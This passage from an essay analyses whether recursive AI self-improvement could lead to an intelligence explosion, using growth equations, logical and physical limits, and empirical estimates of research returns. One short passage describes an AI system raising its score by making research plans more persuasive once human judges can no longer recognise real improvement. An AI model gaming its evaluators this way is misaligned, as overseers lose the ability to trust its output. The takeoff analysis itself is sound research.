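Even a shrinking share of outside data can be enough. Suppose outside data makes up 1/2 of the material in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third, and so on. The share tends towards zero, but so does the model's error, which falls to 1% of its original level after 99 rounds. If the share shrinks faster, from 1/4 to 1/9 to 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original level. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes an earlier version of the result as requiring an "unvanishing" stream of outside signal, unless the system builds explicit symbolic models. Zenil and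 colleagues now think it is too strong to require that the outside share stay above some fixed level.

The paper also includes a small experiment with 48 hidden rules, each of which generates a string of 0s and 1s. Three learning loops started from the same eight digits and added one digit in each of 14 rounds.

| Source of each new digit | Accuracy on later digits | Rules identified exactly |
|---|---|---|
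| The learner's own prediction | 54% | 2% |
| The true digit at a random position | 99% | 88% |
| The true digit where the learner was least certain | 100% | 100% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so the learner that learned from its own predictions gained almost nothing. Yet all three learners agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted. A system's agreement with its own evidence therefore doesn't show that it has improved.

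This limit assumes that nothing outside the model corrects it, and few serious AI projects work that way. Zenil and colleagues count proof checkers, running programs, experiments and the rules of a game as outside correction, even when no person is involved. Schaul's conditions for a closed system also require feedback that matches the real goal. Nobody has established the minimum outside signal a loop needs, and the survey lists this as an open problem.

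A closed system may also have a great deal left to learn, because its inputs can contain far more than anyone has yet worked out from them. A 600-digit number determines its prime factors, though finding them may be beyond every computer on Earth. In another test by Zenil and colleagues, a program that saw only 16 digits predicted later ones with 75% accuracy by averaging over all the rules that fitted, while a small transformer trained on the same digits reached 54%. Under a theorem called the data-processing inequality, no calculation can add information about the outside world beyond what its inputs contain. This limit need not stop progress in mathematics, where the axioms alone determine an endless supply of theorems.

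### Proving that a successor is sound

A machine that accepts only successors it can prove trustworthy faces a logical limit. If the machine and its proposed successor reason in the same formal system of mathematics, the machine would have to prove that everything provable in that system is true before it could trust the successor in general. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) includes this limit in a survey of obstacles to self-improvement.

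Löb's theorem implies that no consistent formal system that can express ordinary arithmetic can prove that everything it proves is true. By the theorem, if such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. A system that could prove that everything it proves is true could prove this conditional for every statement S, including 0 = 1. It could then prove 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

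The machine could still prove that a successor is trustworthy if the successor reasons in a weaker system. But if every machine in a line required such a proof, each would have to reason in a weaker system than the one before, which is the opposite of what self-improvement is meant to achieve.

A simple way to avoid much of the problem is for the successor to submit each proof to the checker that the old machine already uses, even if it finds proofs a thousand times faster. The old machine then doesn't need to prove anything about the successor's reasoning. It must still trust the checker, much as mathematicians trust axioms they can't prove consistent. AI companies don't demand proofs of this kind anyway. Löb's theorem limits how certain a developer can be that a successor is sound, which matters for safety, but it doesn't limit how capable the successor is.

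Yampolskiy also describes the "procrastination paradox". If a machine can make an improvement later with equally good results, it has no reason to make it now. The same will be true tomorrow, so it may never make the improvement. The paradox arises only if waiting has no downside. A machine that earns rewards throughout its life loses some of them by waiting, and a company with competitors loses customers.

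*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) uses logic to argue that, under its assumptions, no machine can design one more intelligent than itself. It argues that a designer would know its creation's code and know that the creation asserts only mathematical truths, so the designer could learn whatever the creation knows by following the code and trusting the results. The argument leaves open whether several designers working together could create a more intelligent machine.

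The word "idealized" matters here. A chess engine's programmers know its code and could in principle work out all its moves by hand, but they lose to it because that would take longer than a lifetime. The people who train a language model also have no proof that everything it asserts is true.

Yampolskiy offers a shorter argument with a similar weakness. He reasons that if a program cannot solve a problem but can rewrite itself into one that can, it was already able to solve the problem by way of the rewrite, so no program can give itself a new ability. By the same reasoning, a child who cannot read can never learn to, because learning would show that the child could already read. The argument works only if "able" covers everything a system might ever become able to do, but forecasts concern what it can do at a particular time.

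### What rewriting leaves unchanged

The computability result that the survey cites limits which problems a self-rewriting program can solve. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, starts with a resource A, such as a database that the program can consult. The program's "layer" is the set of yes-or-no problems that some program with access to A can solve, however long it takes. Lu proves that a program cannot leave its layer by rewriting itself, even if it also rewrites the part that designs the rewrites.

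A fixed interpreter with access to A can run the original program, carry out each rewrite as it occurs, and then run the result, so it can solve whatever the self-rewriting program solves. Therefore, no amount of rewriting will let the program solve the halting problem for its layer, which is to determine for every program with access to A whether it eventually stops.

For ordinary software, A adds nothing that a computer could not work out, so the layer contains every problem that a universal computer can solve. Lu's example is a program that stores more and more answers in a table, so it can answer more questions quickly without leaving its layer. Lu says that the result puts no numerical limit on practical improvement.

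*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, which cites an earlier version of Lu's paper, goes further, treating the result as ruling out the "qualitative capability jump" that stories of self-improvement assume. But Good's argument needs only a machine that is better than people at designing machines. It doesn't require the machine to solve the halting problem, which, as far as anyone knows, people can't solve either.

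Yampolskiy reports Matt Mahoney's proof of a related bound, that the nth version of a self-improving program contains very little more information than the first. Running the first program n times produces version n, so the first program and the number n are enough to reconstruct it. Writing a number as large as a million takes about 20 bits, so a million rewrites add only about 20 bits of information, apart from a small constant.

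Together with Legg's theorem, this means that a closed program can never learn to predict every sequence much more complex than itself. But the program can still become strong. AlphaZero began with a fairly short program, the rules of chess and no human games. If its random choices came from a fixed starting number, Mahoney's bound would apply to it, and the final player would contain barely more information than the untrained one, yet it would still beat every human. AlphaZero's gains came from an enormous amount of calculation, which this measure of information does not count.

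### Worst cases and typical cases

Some tasks have a ceiling because a perfect solution exists. Nobody can improve on perfect play at draughts, which computers have solved. For other tasks, perfect solutions exist but take too long to find. A standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of places. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every case quickly.

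Yampolskiy infers that better answers to such problems must come from more hardware, not higher intelligence. For the hardest cases, more hardware doesn't help much either. If a problem with n parts takes 2^n steps, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more parts in the same time.

But these theorems concern the worst case, and the cases people care about are often much easier. In 2006 a team of mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists. The number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits. The team succeeded because of better methods, a kind of gain that Yampolskiy's inference leaves out.

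Lu's experiments measure how much easier it is for a learner to be right nearly always than to be certain of being right every time. In one example, a hidden rule looks at some of the last three binary digits of a number and answers 1 if an odd number of them are 1s. A learner asks a teacher about 3, 5 and 6 (011, 101 and 110 in binary) and is told 0, 1 and 1. Two rules fit these answers, one that uses the last two digits and one that uses only the first of the three. They give different answers for the number 1 (001), so the learner cannot yet be certain which rule is right.

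Lu then tested when learners could safely stop asking the teacher. In the hardest setting, where unusual kinds of input were rare, learners that had to show they would be wrong at most 2% of the time could stop in 91% of trials. Only 5% of trials allowed learners to stop when they had to be certain about every possible input from the examples they happened to receive. A company can usually sell a system that meets the 2% standard, but progress would stall much sooner if every step of self-improvement required certainty.

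Encryption relies on problems that seem to be hard even in typical cases, so a very intelligent system might be no better than people at reading a well-encrypted message. It would still be far ahead of people at some other tasks. A limit on one task applies to people too, and doesn't show that people are close to the limit on the rest.

### The energy cost of computation

Physics provides a limit that no choice of algorithm can avoid altogether. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, the minimum is:

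```
1.38 × 10^−23 × 310 × 0.693  ≈  3 × 10^−21 joules per bit
```

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. At the minimum energy for erasing a bit, that would be enough to erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) cites estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 to 10^16 arithmetic operations a second. Landauer's limit would allow roughly 700,000 to 7 million bit erasures for each of those operations on the brain's power. It seems that a machine could do far more computation than a brain on the same power.

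The comparison is crude because ordinary computer circuits erase many bits in each arithmetic operation. If they erase 1,000, the gap shrinks to between 700 and 7,000. The brain estimates come from counting neurons and synapses and from comparing parts of the brain with computer programs, and they could be wrong by a large factor. Landauer's principle covers only operations that destroy information, so a computer that never erased anything could in theory do better. Nobody knows how much more intelligent a system becomes when it does a thousand times more computation.

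Physics gives no reason to expect a ceiling near the human level. A human brain runs on 20 watts, so a data centre that draws a gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million brains. Yampolskiy lists limits from the speed of light, quantum noise and gravity, but agrees that today's computers are obviously far from any limit set by the amount of matter in the universe.

A physical ceiling may also have almost no effect on the speed of takeoff. Hutter repeats an argument that Yudkowsky made in 1996, when computers doubled in speed about every two years. If AI systems take over the research and run on the computers they improve, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. Computing speed would become infinite after four years. Physics rules that out, but if it stopped the process after 20 doublings, when computers were about a million times faster,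 the process would reach that limit only two minutes before the four years were up. The argument's main weakness is that it assumes chip factories speed up along with the researchers.

### Ruling out infinite growth

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, ask when growth like this is mathematically possible. A simple form of their model is

```
dA/dt = k A^p
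```

where A is capability, k is a constant and p is the growth exponent. If p is greater than 1, capability becomes infinite at a definite time. For example, let A start at 1, with p = 2 and k = 0.1 a year. Capability reaches 2 after five years, 10 after nine years and 100 after nine years and eleven months, and it becomes infinite at ten years. If p is 1 or less, and k does not itself grow without limit, this never happens.

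Jafari and colleagues then add physical limits. They treat the rate of improvement as the product of two factors, one that depends on the system's capability and one that depends on how fast its hardware can process information. Power, cooling, memory and data connections cap the hardware factor. If that factor is capped and the capability factor grows at most in proportion to capability, then capability cannot become infinite in a finite time.

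Both conditions are necessary for this guarantee. Capping the power of every data centre would not be enough if better AI systems also sped up research more than proportionally. In the equations, capability could still become infinite on a fixed supply of power. No real machine could do that, so the equations would at some point stop describing real machines.

Ruling out infinite growth in a finite time is also much weaker than finding a ceiling. If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential and has no ceiling. A system that doubled its capability every six months would satisfy Jafari and colleagues' guarantee and still be about a million times as capable after ten years. Finding a ceiling would require knowing how much capability a system can gain per bit it processes. Their model includes this quantity, but nobody has measured it.

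Another difficulty is the capability scale, which measures how far a system's errors on a set of benchmarks have fallen towards the lowest possible level. If the errors start at four times that level, the system can gain at most ln 4, or about 1.4 units. Capability on this scale can therefore never become infinite, whatever the value of p. Infinite growth is possible only on a different scale, or if the supposed lowest level of error is wrong.

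### How close people are to the top

Hutter discusses the same problem of scales. He and Shane Legg had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They scored each agent from 0 to 1 by averaging its expected performance over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run, has the highest score. Intelligence on this measure therefore has an upper limit, which Hutter says would at face value make an intelligence explosion impossible.

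Whether improvement levels off depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Suppose perfect chess has a score of 1. A program that improves from 0.9 to 0.99 and then to 0.999 makes smaller and smaller gains. Measured by 1/(1 − score), the same program goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000. Hutter thinks the original scale is more natural, but notes that tiny differences near the top might decide which agent wins a competition, as split seconds do in sport.

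So it is more useful to ask how much more people could achieve at a task if they were better at it. The answer varies by task. An adult who has practised noughts and crosses already plays perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better. Chess had far more room for improvement. Even after people had studied it for centuries, computers became much better than the best human players.

Hutter sees "no good arguments" that people are near the top of the scale for intelligence as a whole. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more than worms, and nothing suggests that the series ends with us. Hutter doubts that people achieve their goals nearly as well as possible, but cannot rule it out, because some behaviour that once seemed irrational turned out to make sense when researchers identified the right goal.

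Hutter was more sceptical about improvement on fixed hardware. He thought an intelligence explosion implausible in a simulated society of intelligent programs with a fixed amount of computing power, even if the programs found better algorithms. But he did not estimate how much better algorithms could become, and the example of sorting twenty names suggests that the gain could be very large. Adding computing power would not necessarily produce an explosion either. If the whole simulated world ran a thousand times faster, its inhabitants would notice no difference and would be no more intelligent, although they would do a thousand years of work in each of our years.

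### Limits that could fall near the human level

A few of the proposed obstacles, such as the difficulty of self-understanding, could stop improvement much closer to human ability. Yampolskiy points out that a squirrel cannot understand how a squirrel's brain works, and suggests that the intelligence a system needs to understand itself may grow exponentially with its complexity. If people are barely intelligent enough to design a mind like their own, a machine at their level might be unable to improve itself. But AI developers train better models every year, even though they poorly understand how a large model's weights produce its answers. They understand the training method, which is far simpler than the resulting model.

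Errors can also build up. Yampolskiy worries about bugs that do no harm at first, pass unnoticed from one version to the next, and eventually combine to break the system. If each new version had a 1% chance of gaining such a bug, there would be a 63% chance of at least one within a hundred versions. Developers can return to an earlier version when something breaks, so the greatest danger is a bug in the evaluator, which could hide the damage. Accumulated bugs might stop a badly run project at any level of ability, but they don't set a particular ceiling for a careful one.

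Byrnes describes a more specific ceiling, arguing that imitation would hold language models near the limits of human knowledge. The formula for self-training supports this argument because it also holds when people wrote the training text. In that case, the best possible successor reproduces human writing, including its mistakes. But this ceiling applies only to models trained solely by imitation, and developers also reward models for correct answers that a computer can check.

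The most serious limit of this kind comes from human judgement. Yampolskiy notes that the science of testing intelligence above the highest human level has barely begun, and that most changes make a system better at some things and worse at others, so it is hard to say whether a program that improves at chess but declines at poker has become more intelligent. Judging is often much easier than doing, but not always. A person can run a program to check a proof they could never have found. But when a panel of scientists scores an AI system's research plans, the plans may become too good for the scientists to recognise further improvement. The system can then raise its score only by making the plans more persuasive.

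*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* observes that none of the impossibility results limits what self-improving systems can achieve under human direction. That is true, but the people giving the direction have limits too. The company could dismiss the panel of scientists and judge each plan by carrying it out. That would remove the ceiling set by their judgement, but each round of improvement would then take as long as the research itself.

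## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

An AI system with plenty of room to improve may still improve slowly. Better AI can do more research, which brings the next improvement sooner. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so the next one also takes more work. Progress speeds up only if the extra research outweighs the extra difficulty.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates both outcomes with a toy model. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of its software. After two months, the same computers can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four systems need four and a half months. Progress slows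 even though the number of systems keeps doubling.

If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the two systems need three papers for the next doubling, which takes them a month and a half. Every later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and in the model the number of systems becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but doublings speed up only if each takes less than twice as many papers as the last.

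### The growth equation

Economists use a more general version of this model. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research produces ideas:

```
dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)
```

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that reflects how productive they are.

The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. Yudkowsky gave an extreme example in his reply to Chollet, which MIRI published. Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, won a game against thousands of people who chose their moves together in an online forum, led by four chess masters.

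The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each time the technology becomes twice as good, its percentage growth rate falls by about 29% if the researchers stay the same. With a fixed number of human researchers, any β above 0 makes growth slower than exponential. Jones attributed the long exponential rise of technology to growth in the number of people doing research.

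AI could change this, because better software can itself supply more researchers. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of compute, C. The number of AI researchers is then C × A. Putting that in place of L gives

```
dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)
```

Since C is fixed, this equation has the same form as the one in Jafari and colleagues' model, dA/dt = kA^p, with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is therefore faster than exponential when λ exceeds β.

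The equation assumes that more AI researchers can keep making progress without more chips for their experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) treats this assumption as a separate condition for an explosion. The equation also describes a growing number of equally able researchers rather than more intelligent ones. Forethought's 2026 paper on the dynamics of explosions treats the equation as something of a lower bound for this reason, since AI systems could also work on raising their intelligence.

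Forethought's 2026 paper uses the letter r for p, while many other papers on this subject use it for the ratio λ/β. The two numbers pass 1 at the same point but differ elsewhere. For example, when λ/β is 1.25, p is 1.2 if λ = 1 and β = 0.8, but only 1.08 if λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32, the default values in *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation.

### How long ten doublings take

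Suppose the first doubling of A takes 12 months. Each later doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. Ten doublings multiply A by about 1,000.

| p | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings | Unlimited doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 31 months | 200 months | Never completed |
| 1 | 12 months | 120 months | Never completed |
| 1.08 | 7 months | 95 months | 222 months |
| 1.2 | 3 months | 70 months | 93 months |
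| 1.5 | 16 days | 40 months | 41 months |

At p = 1.5, a ceiling at ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold gain, would end the process after 40 months, only about a month before the equation would reach infinity. The ceiling barely changes how long the takeoff lasts, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 argument about faster computers. With p = 0.85 and no ceiling, the same gain takes nearly 17 years. No real process could complete unlimited doublings, if only because each pass through the loop takes some time.

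The length of the first doubling matters as much as p. Forethought considers a case in which λ/β is 0.7, so progress slows down, but the first doubling takes only a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still becomes about 30 times better in less than a year. A forecaster could therefore believe that improvement gets steadily harder and still expect a fast takeoff, if AI systems begin with a large enough workforce.

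### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Before anyone fitted Jones's equation to AI, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) put the question of whether AI progress would lead to further progress in numerical form, as a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI system can use its intelligence to get faster computers, a larger "brain" or better algorithms. The return is how much additional intelligence this gives it for the next round of improvements.

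Yudkowsky compared this to the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction's growth depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced by splitting uranium atoms. When k is below 1, the reaction dies out. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down.

There are three broad positions on the corresponding number for AI. If it is below 1, improvement stalls. Yudkowsky's example is a system that gains only log(w) from w units of work. With natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work produce a gain of 6.908. Adding that gain to the original 1,000 units raises the next gain only to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. If the number is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up economic growth, which is what Yudkowsky thought Hanson expected. If it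 is far above 1, a single system could quickly pull ahead of everyone else.

Yudkowsky favoured the last position, again citing how quickly human intelligence evolved. He added that humans never had the chance to use their discoveries to make their brains bigger or faster, as an AI system could. But the speed of human evolution is weak evidence about β, because evolution was not running out of the kind of ideas that AI researchers look for.

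Yudkowsky's k is also different from p. If k stays at 1.1 and every round takes equally long, growth is exponential, which corresponds to p = 1. Growth is faster than exponential only if k rises or the rounds get shorter. Evidence that k is above 1 for AI research would therefore not be enough to show that growth will be faster than exponential.

Yudkowsky's paper proposes that each side write down the curve of returns it assumes, so that historical evidence could rule out some of the curves. He did not try to calculate the return himself.

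### Estimates from software research

If a technology and the research effort behind it have both grown exponentially, economists can estimate λ/β by dividing the growth rate of the technology by that of the effort. For example, if software becomes twice as efficient every year while the number of researchers doubles every two years, efficiency doubles twice for each doubling of researchers, so λ/β is 2.

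In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) used this method and more elaborate statistical ones to study several kinds of software, including the chess program Stockfish. They measured how much less computing each new version of Stockfish between 2013 and 2024 needed to play as well as earlier ones. Progress was fairly steady apart from a large jump in 2020, when Stockfish's developers added a neural network.

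Forethought reports these central estimates from researchers at Epoch AI:

| Type of software | Estimated λ/β |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning from reward with less data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

Most of the estimates are above 1, but the margins of error are wide. For image recognition, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. The chess estimate, which has the best data, is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). That is only slightly more than one standard error below 1. The paper also notes that the estimates above 1 are not statistically significant. So we cannot tell from these data whether software research is above or below the threshold.

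Forethought added a rough estimate for algorithms in general. Their efficiency improved by a median of 28% a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which gives a ratio of 4. Forethought then allowed for gains that measurements of training efficiency miss, such as better prompting and new abilities. Its best guess for AI software was a ratio between about 1 and 4.

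It then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed stock of chips, because past researchers had ever more compute for their experiments. If λ is 1, that range runs from p = 0, where progress is linear, to p = 1.5. The adjustments are reasonable but mostly judgement, and they move the estimate about as much as the data do.

Measuring the inputs is difficult too. An analyst studying chess programs could count only the people who work on the best programs, or everyone who writes game-playing software. In a young field the narrow group may grow much faster, which makes the estimated return lower. If researchers also had more computing power each year and the analyst counts only people, the estimated return is too high. Erdil and colleagues report that the data often cannot reject a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort made no difference. Since that is implausible,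 the failure to reject it shows how little we can learn from such data.

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues had similar trouble in an influential study of research productivity. They wanted to include the falling price of light but could not work out how much research had gone into lowering it, since generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed.

Several well-known forecasts also share the same evidence. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) acknowledge that their paper and Forethought's earlier report both draw heavily on estimates from Epoch AI. The default value in *GATE* also comes from Erdil and colleagues. Agreement among these models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be.

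Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated the returns for image recognition, learning from reward and language models. Their ranges also fall on both sides of 1. They argue that experiments would be more useful than further analysis of such poor historical data. For instance, a laboratory could randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and compute, then compare their progress.

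### Whether ideas get harder too quickly

Thorstad thinks the difficulty of finding new ideas will rise fast enough to prevent an intelligence explosion. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easily caught fish go first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Spending on agricultural research in rich countries rose by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, but crop yields grew more slowly. By 2014, keeping up the steady doubling of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as much research as in 1971. Thorstad argues that even a small decline in research productivity would become very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

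All these examples show that β is above 0, which the growth equation already assumes, but not that β is greater than λ. Evidence from the chip industry suggests that β is less than λ. Transistor counts doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, or about 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of transistors. Forethought reports similar ratios of about 5 to 7 for the price of computing, though it warns that they may be somewhat too high. If chips had been able to do the research themselves and nothing else had limited them, chip progress would have accelerated, even though ideas were getting much harder to find.

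The same calculation applies to Thorstad's dispute with Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom modeled the speed of AI improvement as effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. In one scenario, effort is proportional to the AI's intelligence and recalcitrance is inversely proportional to it, so p equals 2 and intelligence becomes infinite within 18 months. Bostrom justified the falling recalcitrance by supposing that AI systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, in line with trends in chips and software.

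Thorstad rightly objects that effort in the chip industry was far from constant, but correcting for this changes the result only modestly. If λ is 1 and each doubling of effort produces five doublings of capacity, β is 0.2, so p falls from 2 to 1.8. His other objection is more damaging, since doubling the number of transistors on a chip does not double its intelligence.

Thorstad also criticises Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis, which links intelligence to the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers pointed out that Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. As Thorstad notes, this is one case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made, so it is little evidence about later steps. Many people more intelligent than Turing designed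 no computers.

Estimates of λ/β have the same weakness, since they describe the past and the ratio may change. Forethought expects it to fall eventually, reaching zero when software can't improve any further on a fixed stock of chips. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* compares how much each gain in AI raises research productivity with how much harder it makes further gains. While the ratio of the two is above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. As researchers exhaust a particular approach, the ratio falls back below 1 unless someone finds a new one. An explosion could therefore start but stop after several doublings.

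In that model, a company that hires thousands of people and buys many more chips can progress quickly with a ratio below 1, so rapid progress is not evidence that the ratio is above 1. A company whose ratio has just passed 1 might see almost no difference at first. The model also allows a group of companies to pass the threshold together when none has passed it separately, because each benefits from the others' discoveries.

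### Chollet's argument from the history of science

Chollet, who doubted that general intelligence exists, also argued that science is already a self-improving system and has never had runaway growth. Scientists use their discoveries to build better instruments and computers, which they use to make further discoveries. Yet in Chollet's view, physics advanced about as much between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000, and medicine has improved at a steady pace for decades. He attributed this to bottlenecks and diminishing returns. For example, scientists take longer to train, and each can master only a narrower field. He concluded that self-improving systems tend to progress linearly or level off, and cannot keep growing exponentially.

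Yudkowsky countered that world economic output has grown roughly exponentially despite every bottleneck along the way. This answers the claim that feedback never produces exponential growth, but it doesn't show that growth would continue without more people, because the number of workers and researchers also rose. In Jones's equation, growing research effort can sustain steady exponential growth even as ideas get harder to find.

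Chollet's evidence is inconclusive for a similar reason. If science has progressed steadily while the number of scientists has multiplied, that again shows that β is above 0. But finding λ/β requires measuring how much science has advanced, and nobody has a good unit for progress in physics.

Yudkowsky broadly accepted that recent science had not sped up, but blamed scientists' institutions and the limits of human brains. Every new person has to learn from the beginning, while an AI system could copy what another one knows. Thorstad concedes some of this, because one cause of falling research productivity is that people struggle to master an ever larger body of knowledge, and AI systems are very good at that. But he thinks most of the difficulty lies in the problems themselves and would remain whoever did the research. Both explanations are plausible, and the studies of research productivity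 cannot separate them, because until recently people did all the research.

Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but their computers stayed the same, progress might be 50 times faster. In the growth equation, that would correspond to a λ of about 0.57, which would be enough for progress to accelerate if β were 0.5, but not if it were 0.6.

### Why the scale of measurement matters

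Some sceptics argue that each doubling of resources tends to produce about the same gain in ability. A chess program gains roughly the same number of rating points each time its computer becomes twice as fast. A novelist can write a noticeably better book in two years than in one, but an extra day makes no difference. If this holds generally, exponentially growing resources would improve ability only at a steady rate.

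Thorstad cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The study found that in each, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved linearly. Thorstad adds that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, and that it would be implausible to call computers 33 million times more intelligent as a result.

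Better algorithms can break the pattern. In 1977 the inventors of a widely used encryption method challenged the public to find the two prime factors of a 129-digit number, which was estimated at the time to take quadrillions of years. A team did it in 1994, partly because computers were faster but also because mathematicians had found a much better factoring method.

The straight lines also depend on the choice of scale. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, which is logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 means odds of 100 to one. Suppose a program starts with the same rating as an opponent that never improves, then gains 100 points a year. Its rating rises in a straight line, but its odds of beating that opponent grow tenfold every four years. As Forethought's 2026 paper points out, one could truthfully describe the same progress in chess as linear or exponential.

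The growth exponent p also depends on the scale used to measure A. It is 1 if A is the program's odds of winning and 0 if A is its rating. An argument that AI progress is "only linear" therefore means little until someone explains why the chosen scale is the right one. Thorstad invites defenders of the intelligence explosion to name a measure that has grown exponentially, and the odds of winning at chess is such a measure. But those odds don't show that chess programs are getting exponentially better at anything else.

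Whenever Erdil and colleagues fit Jones's equation to data, it may be unclear whether A should be a given measure of progress X, its logarithm or its exponential. They suggest using the version that one would expect to grow exponentially if research effort did. That is sensible, but it builds an assumption about the answer into the measurement.

If the odds became infinite on a particular date, the rating would become infinite on the same date. Whether progress becomes infinite in a finite time is therefore the same on both scales, even though its exponent differs. This doesn't hold for a scale with a maximum, such as the share of tasks that a system gets right.

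The most useful scale for forecasting self-improvement is the amount of AI research a system can do. A software improvement that halves the computing needed to run an AI researcher lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, even if none of them becomes more intelligent. The size of the workforce can therefore still double, even if the sceptics' law of equal steps holds for the ability of each system. How much the doubled workforce achieves then depends on λ.

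### Research gained for each point of capability

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to connect a general measure of AI ability to research output. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their condition for progress that accelerates without any growth in staff or compute is:

```
(return to research) × (research gained per index point)
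                     × (index points gained per unit of efficiency) > 1
```

The return to research is the same ratio of growth rates as before. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the efficiency of AI algorithms has roughly tripled each year, as have the number of staff and the supply of chips, so the return is 1. They measure efficiency in natural logarithms, so one unit is a 2.7-fold gain, which adds about 6.5 points to the index. Each point therefore has to raise research productivity by about 15%.

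If algorithms become twice as efficient, the index rises by about 4.5 points. If each point raises research productivity by 15%, productivity nearly doubles, which is about what the next doubling of efficiency requires when the return is 1. If each point raises it by 9%, productivity grows by only about half, so the next doubling takes longer.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that recent progress brought a 9% gain in productivity per point on the index. Anthropic staff reported in 2026 that AI had made them four times as productive, over a period in which the index rose by about 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to accelerate by itself. But they expect the gain per point to increase, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1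 to GPT-2.

The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate of tenfold a year, which covers later stages of training as well as the first. At that rate, if research effort still tripled, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7% a point, which is below 9%. If Byrnes is right that algorithms have improved by only about 30% a year, the threshold would be above 60%, and the loop would fall far short of it. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how much compute they have used to train each model since 2024, because without those figures outsiders cannot tell how much of the recent progress came from better algorithms.

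## What slows the loop however capable the AI

In the growth equation, improvement is continuous, so every gain speeds up research immediately. In practice, improvement comes in rounds, because a company designs, trains and tests each model before using it to develop the next. In a 2026 Forethought paper on the dynamics of intelligence explosions, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord works out what difference this makes.

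### Rounds that shrink and rounds that do not

The length of one round is its generation time. Let T(n) be the generation time of round n, and G(n) the capability gained in it. Ord proves that capability becomes infinite by a definite date only if both of these conditions hold, and that it always does so if they hold:

```
T(1) + T(2) + T(3) + ...   has a finite sum
G(1) + G(2) + G(3) + ...   grows without limit
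```

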